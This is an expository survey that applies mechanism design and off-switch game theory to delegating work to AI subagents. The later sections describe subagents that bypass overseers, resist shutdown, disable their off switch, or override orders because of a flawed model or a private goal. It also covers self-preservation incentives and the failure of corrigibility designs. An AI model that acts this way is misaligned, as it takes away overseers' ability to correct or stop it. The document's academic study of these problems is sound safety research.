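A principal that cannot tell whether its subagent has the wrong goal or poor judgment can still decide, before the work starts, what the subagent will gain from each result and which decisions it may make. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. Rauba and colleagues divide a mechanism into a transfer rule, which attaches payments or penalties to outcomes, and a decision rule, which restricts which outcomes are possible. A reward influences a subagent only if the subagent values it and understands what earns it. A limit works even without those conditions, as long as the subagent cannot get around it, but it also forbids some decisions that the principal would have welcomed.

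### A bonus for a subagent that may not respond

Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a worker in a gold mine. The mine yields 2,000 dollars or 500, and hard work raises the chance of the higher yield from 1/3 to 2/3. The owner sees the yield but not the work. Let hard work cost the worker the equivalent of 100 dollars. (That cost is invented, and the results below follow from it.)

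If the owner pays a bonus w whenever the mine yields 2,000, hard work gains the worker an extra w/3 on average. This covers the cost of 100 only if w is at least 300. The owner then expects

- 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = 1,000 with no bonus and no hard work;
- 2/3 × 1,700 + 1/3 × 500 = 1,300 if it offers the bonus and the worker responds;
- 1/3 × 1,700 + 2/3 × 500 = 900 if it offers the bonus and the worker does not respond.

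If the worker responds with probability q, the owner expects 900 + 400q, which is more than 1,000 only if q is above 1/4. The owner doesn't need to know why the worker might not respond. A subagent that doesn't care about the money and one that doesn't see how work affects the yield would both collect the bonus whenever the mine happened to do well, and each would cost the owner 100 on average.

An erratic subagent is more expensive than a reliable one. At a bonus of exactly 300, the worker is equally well off whether it works or not. A worker that follows the noisy-choice formula, which makes mistakes more likely when less is at stake, would therefore work only half the time, and the owner would expect 1,100. With a noise β of 20 dollars, the best bonus is about 420. The worker then works 88% of the time and the owner expects about 1,177, well short of 1,300.

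Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that language models may not be rational enough for this kind of analysis. They answer that developers explicitly train and deploy such agents to optimise objectives, so the assumption of rationality may fit these agents better than it fits people. But they also concede that tailored training rewards have not stopped models from developing goals of self-preservation. They suggest adapting other devices from economics, such as audits triggered by anomalies, reputation scores and tournaments between agents, but pose these as research questions and do not test them.

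### A guarantee when the subagent's options are unknown

Unlike the mine owner, the principal of a capable subagent usually does not know everything the subagent could do. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) asked what contract a principal should offer if it knows some of the agent's possible actions but has no idea what the others might be. He judged each contract by the principal's lowest expected payoff across all the sets of actions the agent might have.

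The answer is to pay a fixed share α of the output. Suppose the principal knows of one action that produces an expected output E₀ and costs the subagent c₀. The subagent could take that action and gain αE₀ − c₀. If it takes some other action instead, with expected output E and cost c, that action must be at least as good for it:

αE − c ≥ αE₀ − c₀

Since no action has a cost below zero, αE ≥ αE₀ − c₀, and dividing by α gives E ≥ E₀ − c₀/α. The principal keeps the share 1 − α, so

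principal's expected gain ≥ (1 − α)(E₀ − c₀/α)

With E₀ = 100, c₀ = 25 and α = 1/2, the guarantee is 1/2 × (100 − 50) = 25. Carroll shows that the best share is √(c₀/E₀), which is also 1/2 here, so no other share guarantees more. The principal would gain 50 if the subagent took the known action, but only about 25 if the subagent had discovered a way to produce slightly more than 50 with no effort. The subagent would prefer the new action because it would keep slightly more than 25, while the known action would leave it with 50 − 25 = 25.

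Carroll proves that no other shape of contract has a better guarantee. All the principal knows about the subagent's behaviour is the least the subagent will accept, and a fixed share ties the principal's gain to that amount. A bonus for reaching a target ties the two less closely. Suppose the known action always produces 100, and the principal pays 50 whenever output reaches 60. A subagent that could, without effort, produce 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise would prefer to do that. The principal would then receive about 30 on average and pay out about 25.

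Judging contracts by their worst case can make a principal very cautious. The mine is certain to yield 500, and it yields another 500 on average when the worker idles. By Carroll's formula, the owner gets the best guarantee by paying the worker next to nothing and accepting 1,000. The owner then gives up the chance of 1,300, even if he is fairly sure that the worker would respond to a bonus. Carroll suggests that people may settle for a contract that performs reasonably well under many rough models of their situation, though he doesn't claim that they literally reason from the worst case.

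Carroll shows that a principal cannot improve its guarantee by offering a menu of contracts and seeing which one the subagent chooses. The principal would do strictly better if it could observe the subagent's options directly and fit the contract to them. Under this criterion, a principal gains more from testing what a subagent can do than from trying to infer it from the subagent's choice of contract.

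### How the guarantee weakens and where it fails

Carroll's agent always takes the action that is best for it. Suppose a subagent can fall short of its best by as much as ε, measured in its own gains. Then αE − c ≥ αE₀ − c₀ − ε, and the same steps give

principal's expected gain ≥ (1 − α)(E₀ − c₀/α) − (1 − α)ε/α

The guarantee falls by ε at α = 1/2 but by 9ε at α = 0.1, because a subagent with a small stake in the output can waste much of it while losing little itself. A principal that expects mistakes should therefore offer a larger share. For example, if ε could be as high as 11, a share of 0.5 guarantees 14 and a share of 0.6 guarantees 16.

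Some goal errors have the same effect. A subagent may privately benefit from an action that the principal dislikes, which amounts to a negative cost. If this benefit can be as large as B, it enters the inequality in the same place as ε and lowers the guarantee by (1 − α)B/α. The principal can therefore set the share without knowing whether the subagent is careless or has some other interest, as long as it can bound ε + B. At a share of one half, the guarantee of 25 falls to zero when ε + B reaches 25. Carroll warns that his model does not suit cases where the agent could gain a lot from undesirable actions, such as by stealing all the output.

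The result also depends on output never falling below zero. For example, an unknown action might cost the subagent nothing and produce 100 slightly more than half the time, but otherwise cause damage worth 10,000. The subagent gets 50 if the action succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so its expected reward is slightly more than 25 and it prefers the gamble to the known action. The principal's expected loss is about 4,975.

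If the principal knows that the damage cannot exceed 10,000, it can pay the subagent a share of any improvement over that worst outcome. The subagent then earns less if it causes damage, but the principal has to pay it for every day on which nothing terrible happens. The best result the principal can guarantee itself, by Carroll's formula, is a loss of about 880, so a principal that judged by the worst case would do the work itself or leave it undone.

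The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to allow for the possibility that an AI agent can take severely harmful actions, such as sabotage. Its research agenda lists as an open problem which mechanism would be best for a principal that must trade off the model's usefulness against a lower probability of harm.

### Subagents that learn what pays

The subagents discussed so far knew, at least approximately, what each action would bring them, but many systems learn this by trial. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a principal and an agent that interact over T rounds. The agent does not know the principal's strategy and chooses its actions using a rule that learns from past rounds.

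Regret measures how well the agent learns. It is how much more the agent would have gained over all T rounds by following the best fixed plan, which assigns one action to each message the principal might send. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Many common algorithms have this property. Let U* be the most the principal could get from an agent that always responded perfectly to a strategy announced in advance.

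If the agent's average regret is r, the principal can use one fixed strategy to secure at least U* minus a loss of order √r. The principal has to know how large the regret might be, but not which algorithm the agent uses. The square root appears because rare large mistakes can produce a small average regret. For example, an agent with an average regret of 0.01 might be making a mistake one time in ten and losing 0.1 each time. The principal can lose 1 from each of these mistakes, for an average loss of 0.1, ten times the agent's.

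For standard algorithms, total regret grows roughly as √T, so r shrinks as 1/√T. The principal's worst-case loss then shrinks only as the fourth root of 1/T, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

In this framework, learning and some other kinds of imperfect reasoning are special cases of responding almost perfectly. For example, Lin and Chen show that an agent whose beliefs are slightly wrong falls only slightly short of its best response, and they give a similar bound for noisy choice. With two options, gains on a scale from 0 to 1 and a noise β of 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 0.063. The square root of that is 0.25, so even modest noise leaves the principal with a weak guarantee.

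A principal might also do better than U* by exploiting the way an agent learns. Some no-regret learners mostly choose the action with the highest average payoff so far. Such an agent would keep working for some time after a generous bonus ended, because its average payoff from working would still be high. Lin and Chen construct a case in which the principal does significantly better than U* against this type of learner, although the principal in that case influences the agent through information, not pay. The principal cannot do this against an agent with no swap regret, meaning one that could not have gained much by replacing every instance of one action with another, such as resting each time it had chosen to work. Against that agent, the principal can exceed U* by at most an amount of order r, where r is now the average swap regret.

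These results assume that the agent has no private information, although the principal may have some. Earlier work that Lin and Chen cite found that when the agent has private information, the upper limit can fail even if the agent has no swap regret. The model also requires the agent to learn from one round to the next, so it describes a subagent in training, or one that keeps records of earlier jobs, better than a language model that starts each job afresh.

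### What the contract leaves out

Economists worry about rewards largely because the principal has to pay them. A developer that trains a subagent by awarding it points pays almost nothing for each point. In Carroll's derivation, output is at least E₀ − c₀/α, so if a larger α cost the principal nothing, it could raise α until the guaranteed output was close to E₀. The principal would still need to know whether training has produced a subagent that pursues the points, and whether the points measure what the principal wants.

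An ideal contract would specify a reward for every action in every situation, but no real contract does. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers cannot think of everything. Some terms take too much effort to work out, and others depend on facts that a court could not verify or on qualities that nobody yet knows how to teach a machine. Designers also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting to fill them when they know more. An incomplete reward is therefore not necessarily a sign of careless engineering.

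In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It trains in an empty room, but when it starts work there is a vase in its path. Its reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases, because she would expect breaking it to cost her money, her job or her reputation, or to make her feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten parts of an agreement implied terms.

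Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need something similar. They propose that the machine should be able to predict what the people around it would condemn, and should count that condemnation against an action. They consider programming a community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, nobody will care about the vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing can probably predict much of what people would condemn. But it may not give those predictions enough weight, and the paper offers no method for ensuring that it does.

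Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Holmström and Milgrom showing that when a principal can measure only some parts of a job, it can be better to reward those parts less strongly than one could. If a health authority rewards its vaccine subagent only for fast delivery, the subagent has a reason to neglect safe storage, and a larger reward strengthens that reason.

Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives general conditions under which optimising a fixed measure leads to arbitrarily large losses. This happens when the measure omits something the principal values and the omitted thing draws on the same resources as the things the measure includes.

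An invented example shows how this happens. A subagent divides 100 hours between speeding up deliveries (x hours) and checking refrigerators (z hours). The authority values the result at ln x + ln z, where ln is the natural logarithm, but rewards only x. The subagent starts with 20 hours on deliveries and 80 on refrigerators, which gives a value of 7.38. As it moves hours to deliveries, the value rises to 7.82 at an even split, and the reward seems to be working. But the value then falls, to 4.60 at 99 hours on deliveries and about zero at 99.99. It keeps falling without limit as the time spent checking refrigerators approaches zero.

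A lazy subagent that stopped at 70 hours would leave the authority with 7.65, far more than a diligent one would. A subagent's rationality errors can therefore protect a principal from a badly chosen goal, and a more capable subagent would remove that protection. The dissertation identifies two theoretical remedies. One is to keep revising the incentives as the work proceeds, which requires the principal to stay involved. The other is to have the system keep its impact on the world small, which is closer to a limit than to a reward.

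### Caps on discretion

A principal that cannot use payments can still choose which decisions a subagent may make. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the study of this problem to the economist Bengt Holmström, who in 1977 considered an agent that knows more than its principal but has a constant bias. Wide discretion lets the agent act on both its knowledge and its bias.

Suppose the right decision θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the principal's loss is the square of the difference between the actual decision and θ, as in the vaccine orders. The subagent knows θ and always wants θ + b, with b = 0.2. A principal that decides alone does best by choosing 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the subagent full discretion, the loss is b² = 0.04.

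A cap does better still. When the cap binds, the principal knows only that θ is high, so the cap should equal the average θ in those cases. A subagent facing a cap k runs into it whenever θ is above k − b, and the average θ in that range is (1 + k − b)/2. Setting this equal to k gives

k = 1 − b = 0.8

For θ below 0.6, the subagent still orders 0.2 too much, which contributes 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the expected loss. For θ between 0.6 and 1, it orders 0.8, sometimes too much and sometimes too little, which contributes about 0.005. The total is 0.029. For other values of b up to 0.5, the same calculation gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3.

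| Lean b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss if the principal decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a lean of 0.3, giving the subagent full discretion is worse for the principal than not delegating, but delegating with a cap is still worthwhile. At 0.5, the cap equals the decision the principal would have made without delegating, so the principal gains nothing from the subagent's knowledge.

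Random error also reduces the value of delegation. If the subagent has a lean of 0.2 and a random error with variance s², the expected loss from full discretion is 0.04 + s², ignoring that some orders will fall outside the range from 0 to 1. This loss exceeds 0.083 once s² is above about 0.043, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.21.

A cap combined with a floor can help against random errors as well as against a lean. Suppose a subagent has no lean, but its order is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. With full discretion, its loss is 0.04. If the purchasing system cuts every order above 0.8 down to 0.8 and raises every order below 0.2 to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.029. These limits give the same loss for a subagent that always leans 0.2 upwards and for one that always leans 0.2 downwards. A principal that knew its subagent typically missed by 0.2, but not whether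 the cause was bias or carelessness, could therefore set the same two limits in every case. The losses match this exactly only because the numbers are so symmetrical, but extreme orders are suspect whether the cause is bias or carelessness.

*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives general conditions under which the best limit is a single range of permitted decisions, and shows that they hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently close to the principal's. According to Ball and Gao, if the agent's bias changes sharply with the situation, allowing only two decisions can be better than allowing a range. For a range to be optimal, high needs must also not become rare too quickly. With a constant bias of 0.2, a range is optimal as long as the probability density of θ falls by less than about 40% for each step of 0.1.

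The cap in the example also assumes that the subagent already knows θ. Ball and Gao study an agent that must work to learn θ, when the principal cannot see whether it has tried. The best limits then often combine a cap with a ban on the decision the agent would take if it knew nothing, and on decisions close to it. An agent with a lean of 0.2 and no information would choose 0.7, so the principal forbids 0.7 and the decisions near it. This makes guessing less attractive and gives the agent more reason to investigate. For the health authority, this would mean banning the usual order size, so that the subagent has to find out whether the region needs more or less.

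As a result, for some levels of effort that investigating requires, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. An unbiased agent with no information would choose 0.5, which is also what the principal would want from it, so banning 0.5 hurts both of them. When the agent is biased, the principal loses less by banning its favourite guess. This assumes that the subagent finds investigating an effort and cares which decision results. A language model might skip the investigation out of habit, and then the ban would only make its guesses worse.

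Limits have one clear advantage over Carroll's share of output. If the principal can enforce a list of permitted decisions, the list excludes disastrous actions that nobody thought of, although it also excludes good ones.

### Limits for unknown preferences

The best cap depends on b, which the principal usually doesn't know. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that, for any distribution of biases, a principal that dislikes large misses strongly enough should set one cap for all agents rather than offer them different terms to choose from.

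A principal that delegates many decisions can do more, because it can restrict them jointly. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) looked for the rules that would serve a principal best if its agent had the worst preferences it might have. Under the rules he found, every type of agent behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences, a property he called aligned delegation.

His main example is a school that lets a teacher grade a class. The teacher knows how well each student did, but might be harsh, lenient or biased in a more complicated way. If the school can assume only that the teacher wants better students to have higher grades, it should ask for a ranking and assign the grades itself, for instance an A to the top 10% and an A− to the next 15%. Harsh and lenient teachers would both rank the students honestly, since neither can change how many of each grade there are. If students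 must be graded one at a time, the school can instead give the teacher a fixed list of grades to use once each. This version needs the stronger assumption that each party's loss grows with the square of the gap between the grade given and the grade that party wanted.

If the agent's bias is unknown but constant, the school can allow more freedom by fixing only the class average, say at 3.0, and letting the teacher give any grades that meet it. The same rule would work for vaccine orders. Suppose one district needs 80 doses and another needs 140, the subagent wants to give each of them 30 too many, and the authority has fixed the total at 200. The subagent would like to order 110 and 170, which is 80 over the total, so it takes 40 off each and orders 70 and 130. An authority that knew both needs and had to keep to 200 would take 10 off each and order the same amounts. The size of the bias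 doesn't affect the result.

The remaining loss comes from fixing the total in advance, since the districts needed 220. This loss shrinks as the number of decisions grows, because high and low needs partly cancel. If each θ is drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1, the expected loss per decision is 1/(12N) for N decisions. It is 0.028 with three decisions, slightly less than under the best cap for a single decision with a known lean of 0.2, and 0.008 with ten. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, found more generally that a suitable cap across many independent decisions brings the principal close to the result it would get if it knew everything the agent knows.

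A fixed total removes a constant bias but does little about random error. If the subagent misjudges each district's need independently, with variance s², the total only forces the average error to zero. With N districts, a fraction 1 − 1/N of the variance remains, which is 90% for ten districts. The authority's decision to use a total should therefore depend on whether it thinks the subagent consistently wants too much or misreads its tables.

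Some rules also require more assumptions about the subagent's goals than others. Frankel notes that a fixed average would work badly with a teacher who likes to give everyone a B, or one who likes to give many As and many Ds. For such teachers, the school would have to fix the spread of the grades as well as their average. Even ranking works only if the teacher does not want the best students to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann showed with their minus-sign argument that behaviour alone cannot establish this, and a subagent with the opposite preference would reverse the ranking.

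Frankel also explains that adding money would not help in the worst case, because the principal would have to know how much the agent values money compared with the decisions themselves. A righteous teacher would ignore a bonus and do what she thought right for her students, while an apathetic one would maximise her bonus first and consider the students afterwards. The principal of a subagent has the same problem, because how often a subagent chooses one option over another doesn't show how strongly it wants either.

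Finally, high and low needs cancel out only if they are largely independent of one another. In an epidemic, every district needs more doses at once. A total fixed in the spring would then be far too low, and the subagent would have no permitted way to exceed it, even though it might be the first to know.

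## Stopping and correcting a subagent

A limit set before the work begins applies to every case, including the ones nobody foresaw. A principal can be more selective if the subagent submits each proposed action and the principal may stop it. This arrangement, called deference, works only if the subagent asks and then accepts the answer. A subagent with enough control over its own software might do neither. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so almost any task gives a subagent a reason to stay on, even if it has no survival instinct.

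### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a subagent would choose to leave its off switch working. Their game has two players, a subagent and an overseer who can switch it off. The subagent is considering an action worth U to the overseer, where U may be positive or negative. The overseer knows U but cannot fully explain it, so the subagent has only a probability for each value U might take. The subagent moves first and has three options:

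- it can act at once, bypassing the overseer, for a payoff of U;
- it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for an answer;
- it can shut itself down, for a payoff of 0.

If the subagent defers, the overseer either permits the action, for a payoff of U, or switches the subagent off, for a payoff of 0. Both players receive the same payoff, because the subagent's only aim is to serve the overseer. Its incentive to defer is

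Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the values of U that the subagent thinks possible, and π(U) is the probability that the overseer permits an action worth U. The first term is the expected value of deferring. The second is the value of the better alternative, which is E[U] for acting at once or 0 for shutting down. The subagent defers when Δ is positive.

A rational overseer permits an action if U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Deferring then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. This payoff is never below U or 0, so its average cannot be below E[U] or 0 either. Δ is therefore never negative, and it is strictly positive if the subagent thinks U could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value, since the subagent learns the sign of U from the overseer's answer before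 anything irreversible happens.

The answer has this value only because it depends on U. If a loose wire cut the power half the time regardless of the proposal, waiting would be worth half of E[U], and the subagent could always do at least as well by acting or shutting down.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Suppose the health authority's subagent proposes to buy vaccine from a new supplier. In this invented example, the purchase is worth +10 to the authority if the supplier's refrigeration is reliable, which has probability 0.7, and −20 if it is not. The overseer is a pharmacist who knows the supplier. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the pharmacist is never wrong, deferring has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she permits the purchase if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Δ is therefore 7 − 1 = 6.

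Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e. Then

value of deferring = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

Deferring is worth at least 1, the value of acting at once, as long as e is no more than 6/13, or about 0.46. The subagent should therefore ask even a pharmacist who is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If she is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 0.5, so the subagent acts at once. The authority should want it to do so, since the authority also gains 1 instead of 0.5.

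Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the overseer's mistakes with the noisy-choice formula and assumed that the subagent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². They found that

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

where π′(U) is how quickly the overseer's approval becomes more likely as U rises, and C is the event that the overseer overrules what the subagent would have done alone. The incentive to defer is therefore strongest when the subagent is unsure and the overseer's answers track the stakes. It is weakest when the subagent has a clear view of what to do and the overseer's answers are erratic. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

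*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed both assumptions. It showed that for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, the subagent's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probabilities that the overseer answers correctly when it is good and when it is bad. If the pharmacist blocks good purchases with probability f and approves bad ones with probability g, the value of deferring to her is 7(1 − f) − 6g. If she approves everything, this value is 1, the same as not asking her. If she never approves a bad purchase, asking her is better than not asking, even if she blocks 85% of the good ones.

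Wängberg and colleagues fit mistakes into standard game theory by treating an overseer who errs as a rational person who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive because people who make mistakes are not trying to achieve the worst result. They are right about the interpretation, but the calculations still hold because an overseer with only two possible answers can be wrong in only one way. Their more serious criticism is that the subagent in the earlier model never learns what the overseer wants.

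In their own model, the overseer first sends the subagent a record of her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The subagent estimates her utility function from these choices and then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. The main results of the original game still hold. An uncertain subagent always defers to a rational overseer, and a subagent with no uncertainty never defers to an overseer who makes mistakes.

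Benavoli and colleagues also consider the case where communication lowers the subagent's utility. A subagent with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfect overseer, because it would lose utility by asking for an answer it already has. In the vaccine example, if each question lowers utility by c, deferring to a perfect pharmacist is worth 7 − c, so the subagent asks only if c is at most 6. An authority that wants its subagent to ask should therefore not penalise it for asking.

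### What blind obedience costs

A subagent that always obeyed would avoid these calculations, but it could never do better than the orders it received. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does whatever seems best. The paper proves that the best robot of the second kind does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

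For example, if the pharmacist is wrong 30% of the time, following her decisions yields 3.1 per purchase on average, while perfect decisions would yield 7. Over many purchases, a subagent could learn her preferences and recover some of the difference, but only by sometimes overruling her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the subagent can eventually gain by overruling her, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences, because her orders are poorer evidence of them.

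All of this assumes that the subagent models the person correctly. When Milli and colleagues left some of the features people cared about out of the robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Suppose the authority chooses an expensive supplier because it can deliver during a strike, but the subagent's model includes only price and speed. The subagent will treat the order as a mistake and correct it. Giving it more orders does not fix this. According to *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a robot with such a gap in its model keeps taking suboptimal actions indefinitely with some probability.

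Irrelevant extra features did much less harm than missing ones. They made the robot more obedient, but it still eventually gained as much as possible from its autonomy. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend models that are too complex over ones that are too simple. They also propose a check in which the robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation, and then tests whether its model can account for them. If not, it keeps obeying. The check improved results when features were missing and did not reduce long-run performance when none were.

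### An overseer who knows less than the subagent

In the original game, the overseer knows everything relevant to the decision, but a principal that delegates often doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives each side only part of the information and finds that a subagent may bypass even a perfectly rational overseer whose goals it shares.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files, and her assistant obtains code for this from another agent. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

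| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The expected payoff over all four cases is 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that the code is modern whenever she is asked, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

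If the assistant in this example could say which code it has, it would ask every time, and the expected payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best strategies. When it can communicate only part, however, allowing it one more possible message can make it go from always asking to almost never asking.

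Giving the overseer more information can also make a subagent ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asked when the user could see only the first digit of the version number. When she could see the whole number, the best strategy was for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. Her extra information allowed a better division of labour, in which the assistant sometimes had to act alone. A principal should therefore not assume that a subagent that starts asking less often has acquired a different goal.

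### A subagent that is too sure of itself

A subagent's rationality errors can also stop it from deferring. Suppose the vaccine subagent wrongly puts the probability of a good purchase at 0.95 instead of 0.7. It then values acting immediately at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and deferring at 9.5 − 10.5e, where e is the pharmacist's error rate. It defers only if e is at most about 0.095. If it put the probability at 0.99, it would defer only if the pharmacist was wrong less than 2% of the time.

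Suppose the pharmacist is in fact wrong 20% of the time. The overconfident subagent values deferring at 7.4 and acting at 8.5, so it acts. Under the true probabilities, deferring is worth 4.4 to the authority and acting is worth 1. The subagent is trying to help and calculates correctly from its beliefs, but its choice leaves the authority 3.4 worse off on average than deferring would.

A subagent can be overconfident because of how it represents its beliefs. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a subagent learned from 30 noisy choices. When it kept only its best estimate of the overseer's utility function, which they compare to using an ordinary neural network, it never deferred. The three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty led to decisions similar to one another's, although some needed much less computing. So even a rough estimate of its own uncertainty may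 be enough to make a subagent defer, provided the estimate is nonzero.

Developers could make a subagent less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the subagent created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many options. The incentive to defer also depends on the off switch being the subagent's only source of information about the proposed action's value to the human. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

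### A subagent that serves something else

So far the subagent has had the same goals as the authority. Suppose instead that training has biased it toward the new supplier, so that it gains an extra B whenever the purchase goes ahead. Acting at once is worth 1 + B to it, and deferring to a pharmacist who is never wrong is worth 0.7 × (10 + B) = 7 + 0.7B. It therefore defers as long as B is at most 20, where its private gain offsets the harm of a bad purchase. Above 20, it gains from even a bad purchase, so deferring can only reduce its payoff. If the pharmacist is wrong 10% of the time, the limit on B falls to about 13.8.

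The authority might see exactly the same behaviour, a purchase made without asking, in three different situations:

| Situation | Value of acting, to the subagent | Value of deferring, to the subagent | Effect of acting on the authority, compared with deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist is wrong half the time | 1 | 0.5 | gains 0.5 |
| The pharmacist is wrong 20% of the time, and the subagent is overconfident (0.95) | 8.5 | 7.4 | loses 3.4 |
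| The pharmacist is wrong 20% of the time, and the subagent has a private gain of 10 | 11 | 10.6 | loses 3.4 |

The authority should find a better overseer if the current one is unreliable, correct the subagent's beliefs if they are wrong, and change the subagent's goal if it doesn't serve the principal. The theorem on the off-switch game covers only doubts about the overseer. It assumes that the subagent's beliefs are accurate and that it serves the principal, which are the two things a principal is least able to check.

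*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show how much depends on this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a setting in which a machine serves a person whose goals it must infer.) In the first game, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine values the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead. Orders only give the machine information about θ, and the faulty machine values the risky action at 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. This alone reduces the expected payoff by 2.5, more than the most the person can gain in any other case. Adding a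 shutdown command does not help, since the faulty machine ignores that too.

Carey's sign error is a goal error, but he notes that a wrong prior (the machine's beliefs before it sees any evidence) could cause the same problem. He also describes a fault that the check proposed by Milli and colleagues would not detect. Suppose a machine has one internal label for two different actions and always performs the worse one. Each time the person orders the better action, the machine records the label it predicted, so its model appears to predict her orders perfectly. If the better action is shutting down, the machine can pass the check and then ignore every order to shut down.

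*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate between Carey and Milli and colleagues over whether it is desirable or a flaw for a machine to treat a shutdown order as evidence to be weighed. The two sides have different situations in mind. Weighing orders is useful for everyday instructions, where the subagent may well know better and mistakes do little harm. But a principal uses the off switch when it suspects that the subagent's judgment has failed, so it makes little sense for the switch to depend on that judgment.

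### Designs that do not rely on the subagent's doubts

Carey proposes a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system's decisions and is simple enough for engineers to verify. In his game, a machine with this module gives the person an expected payoff of 0.9. She orders the safe action and gains 1 if the machine works properly, and she shuts it down otherwise.

The override fails if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey tried two ways of removing its incentive to do this. A large reward for shutting down makes every machine shut down, including those that work properly, and the resulting utility is zero. The other method, called utility indifference, gives the machine exactly what it would have expected to gain by continuing, so that it is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. But in Carey's simple version, the smallest benefit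 from avoiding the button, such as being able to reuse its parts, is enough to make the machine avoid it. If the designer removes this flaw by keeping the machine exactly indifferent, its goals no longer determine what it does.

Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a system that keeps its shutdown module even when much else in the system is wrong, though he does not construct one. The module would also have to cover anything the system starts, so *Human Control* (2023) includes any subagents in its definition of shutdown.

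Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem on why this is hard. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z), that it plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and that it cares about what happens but not about whether it tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

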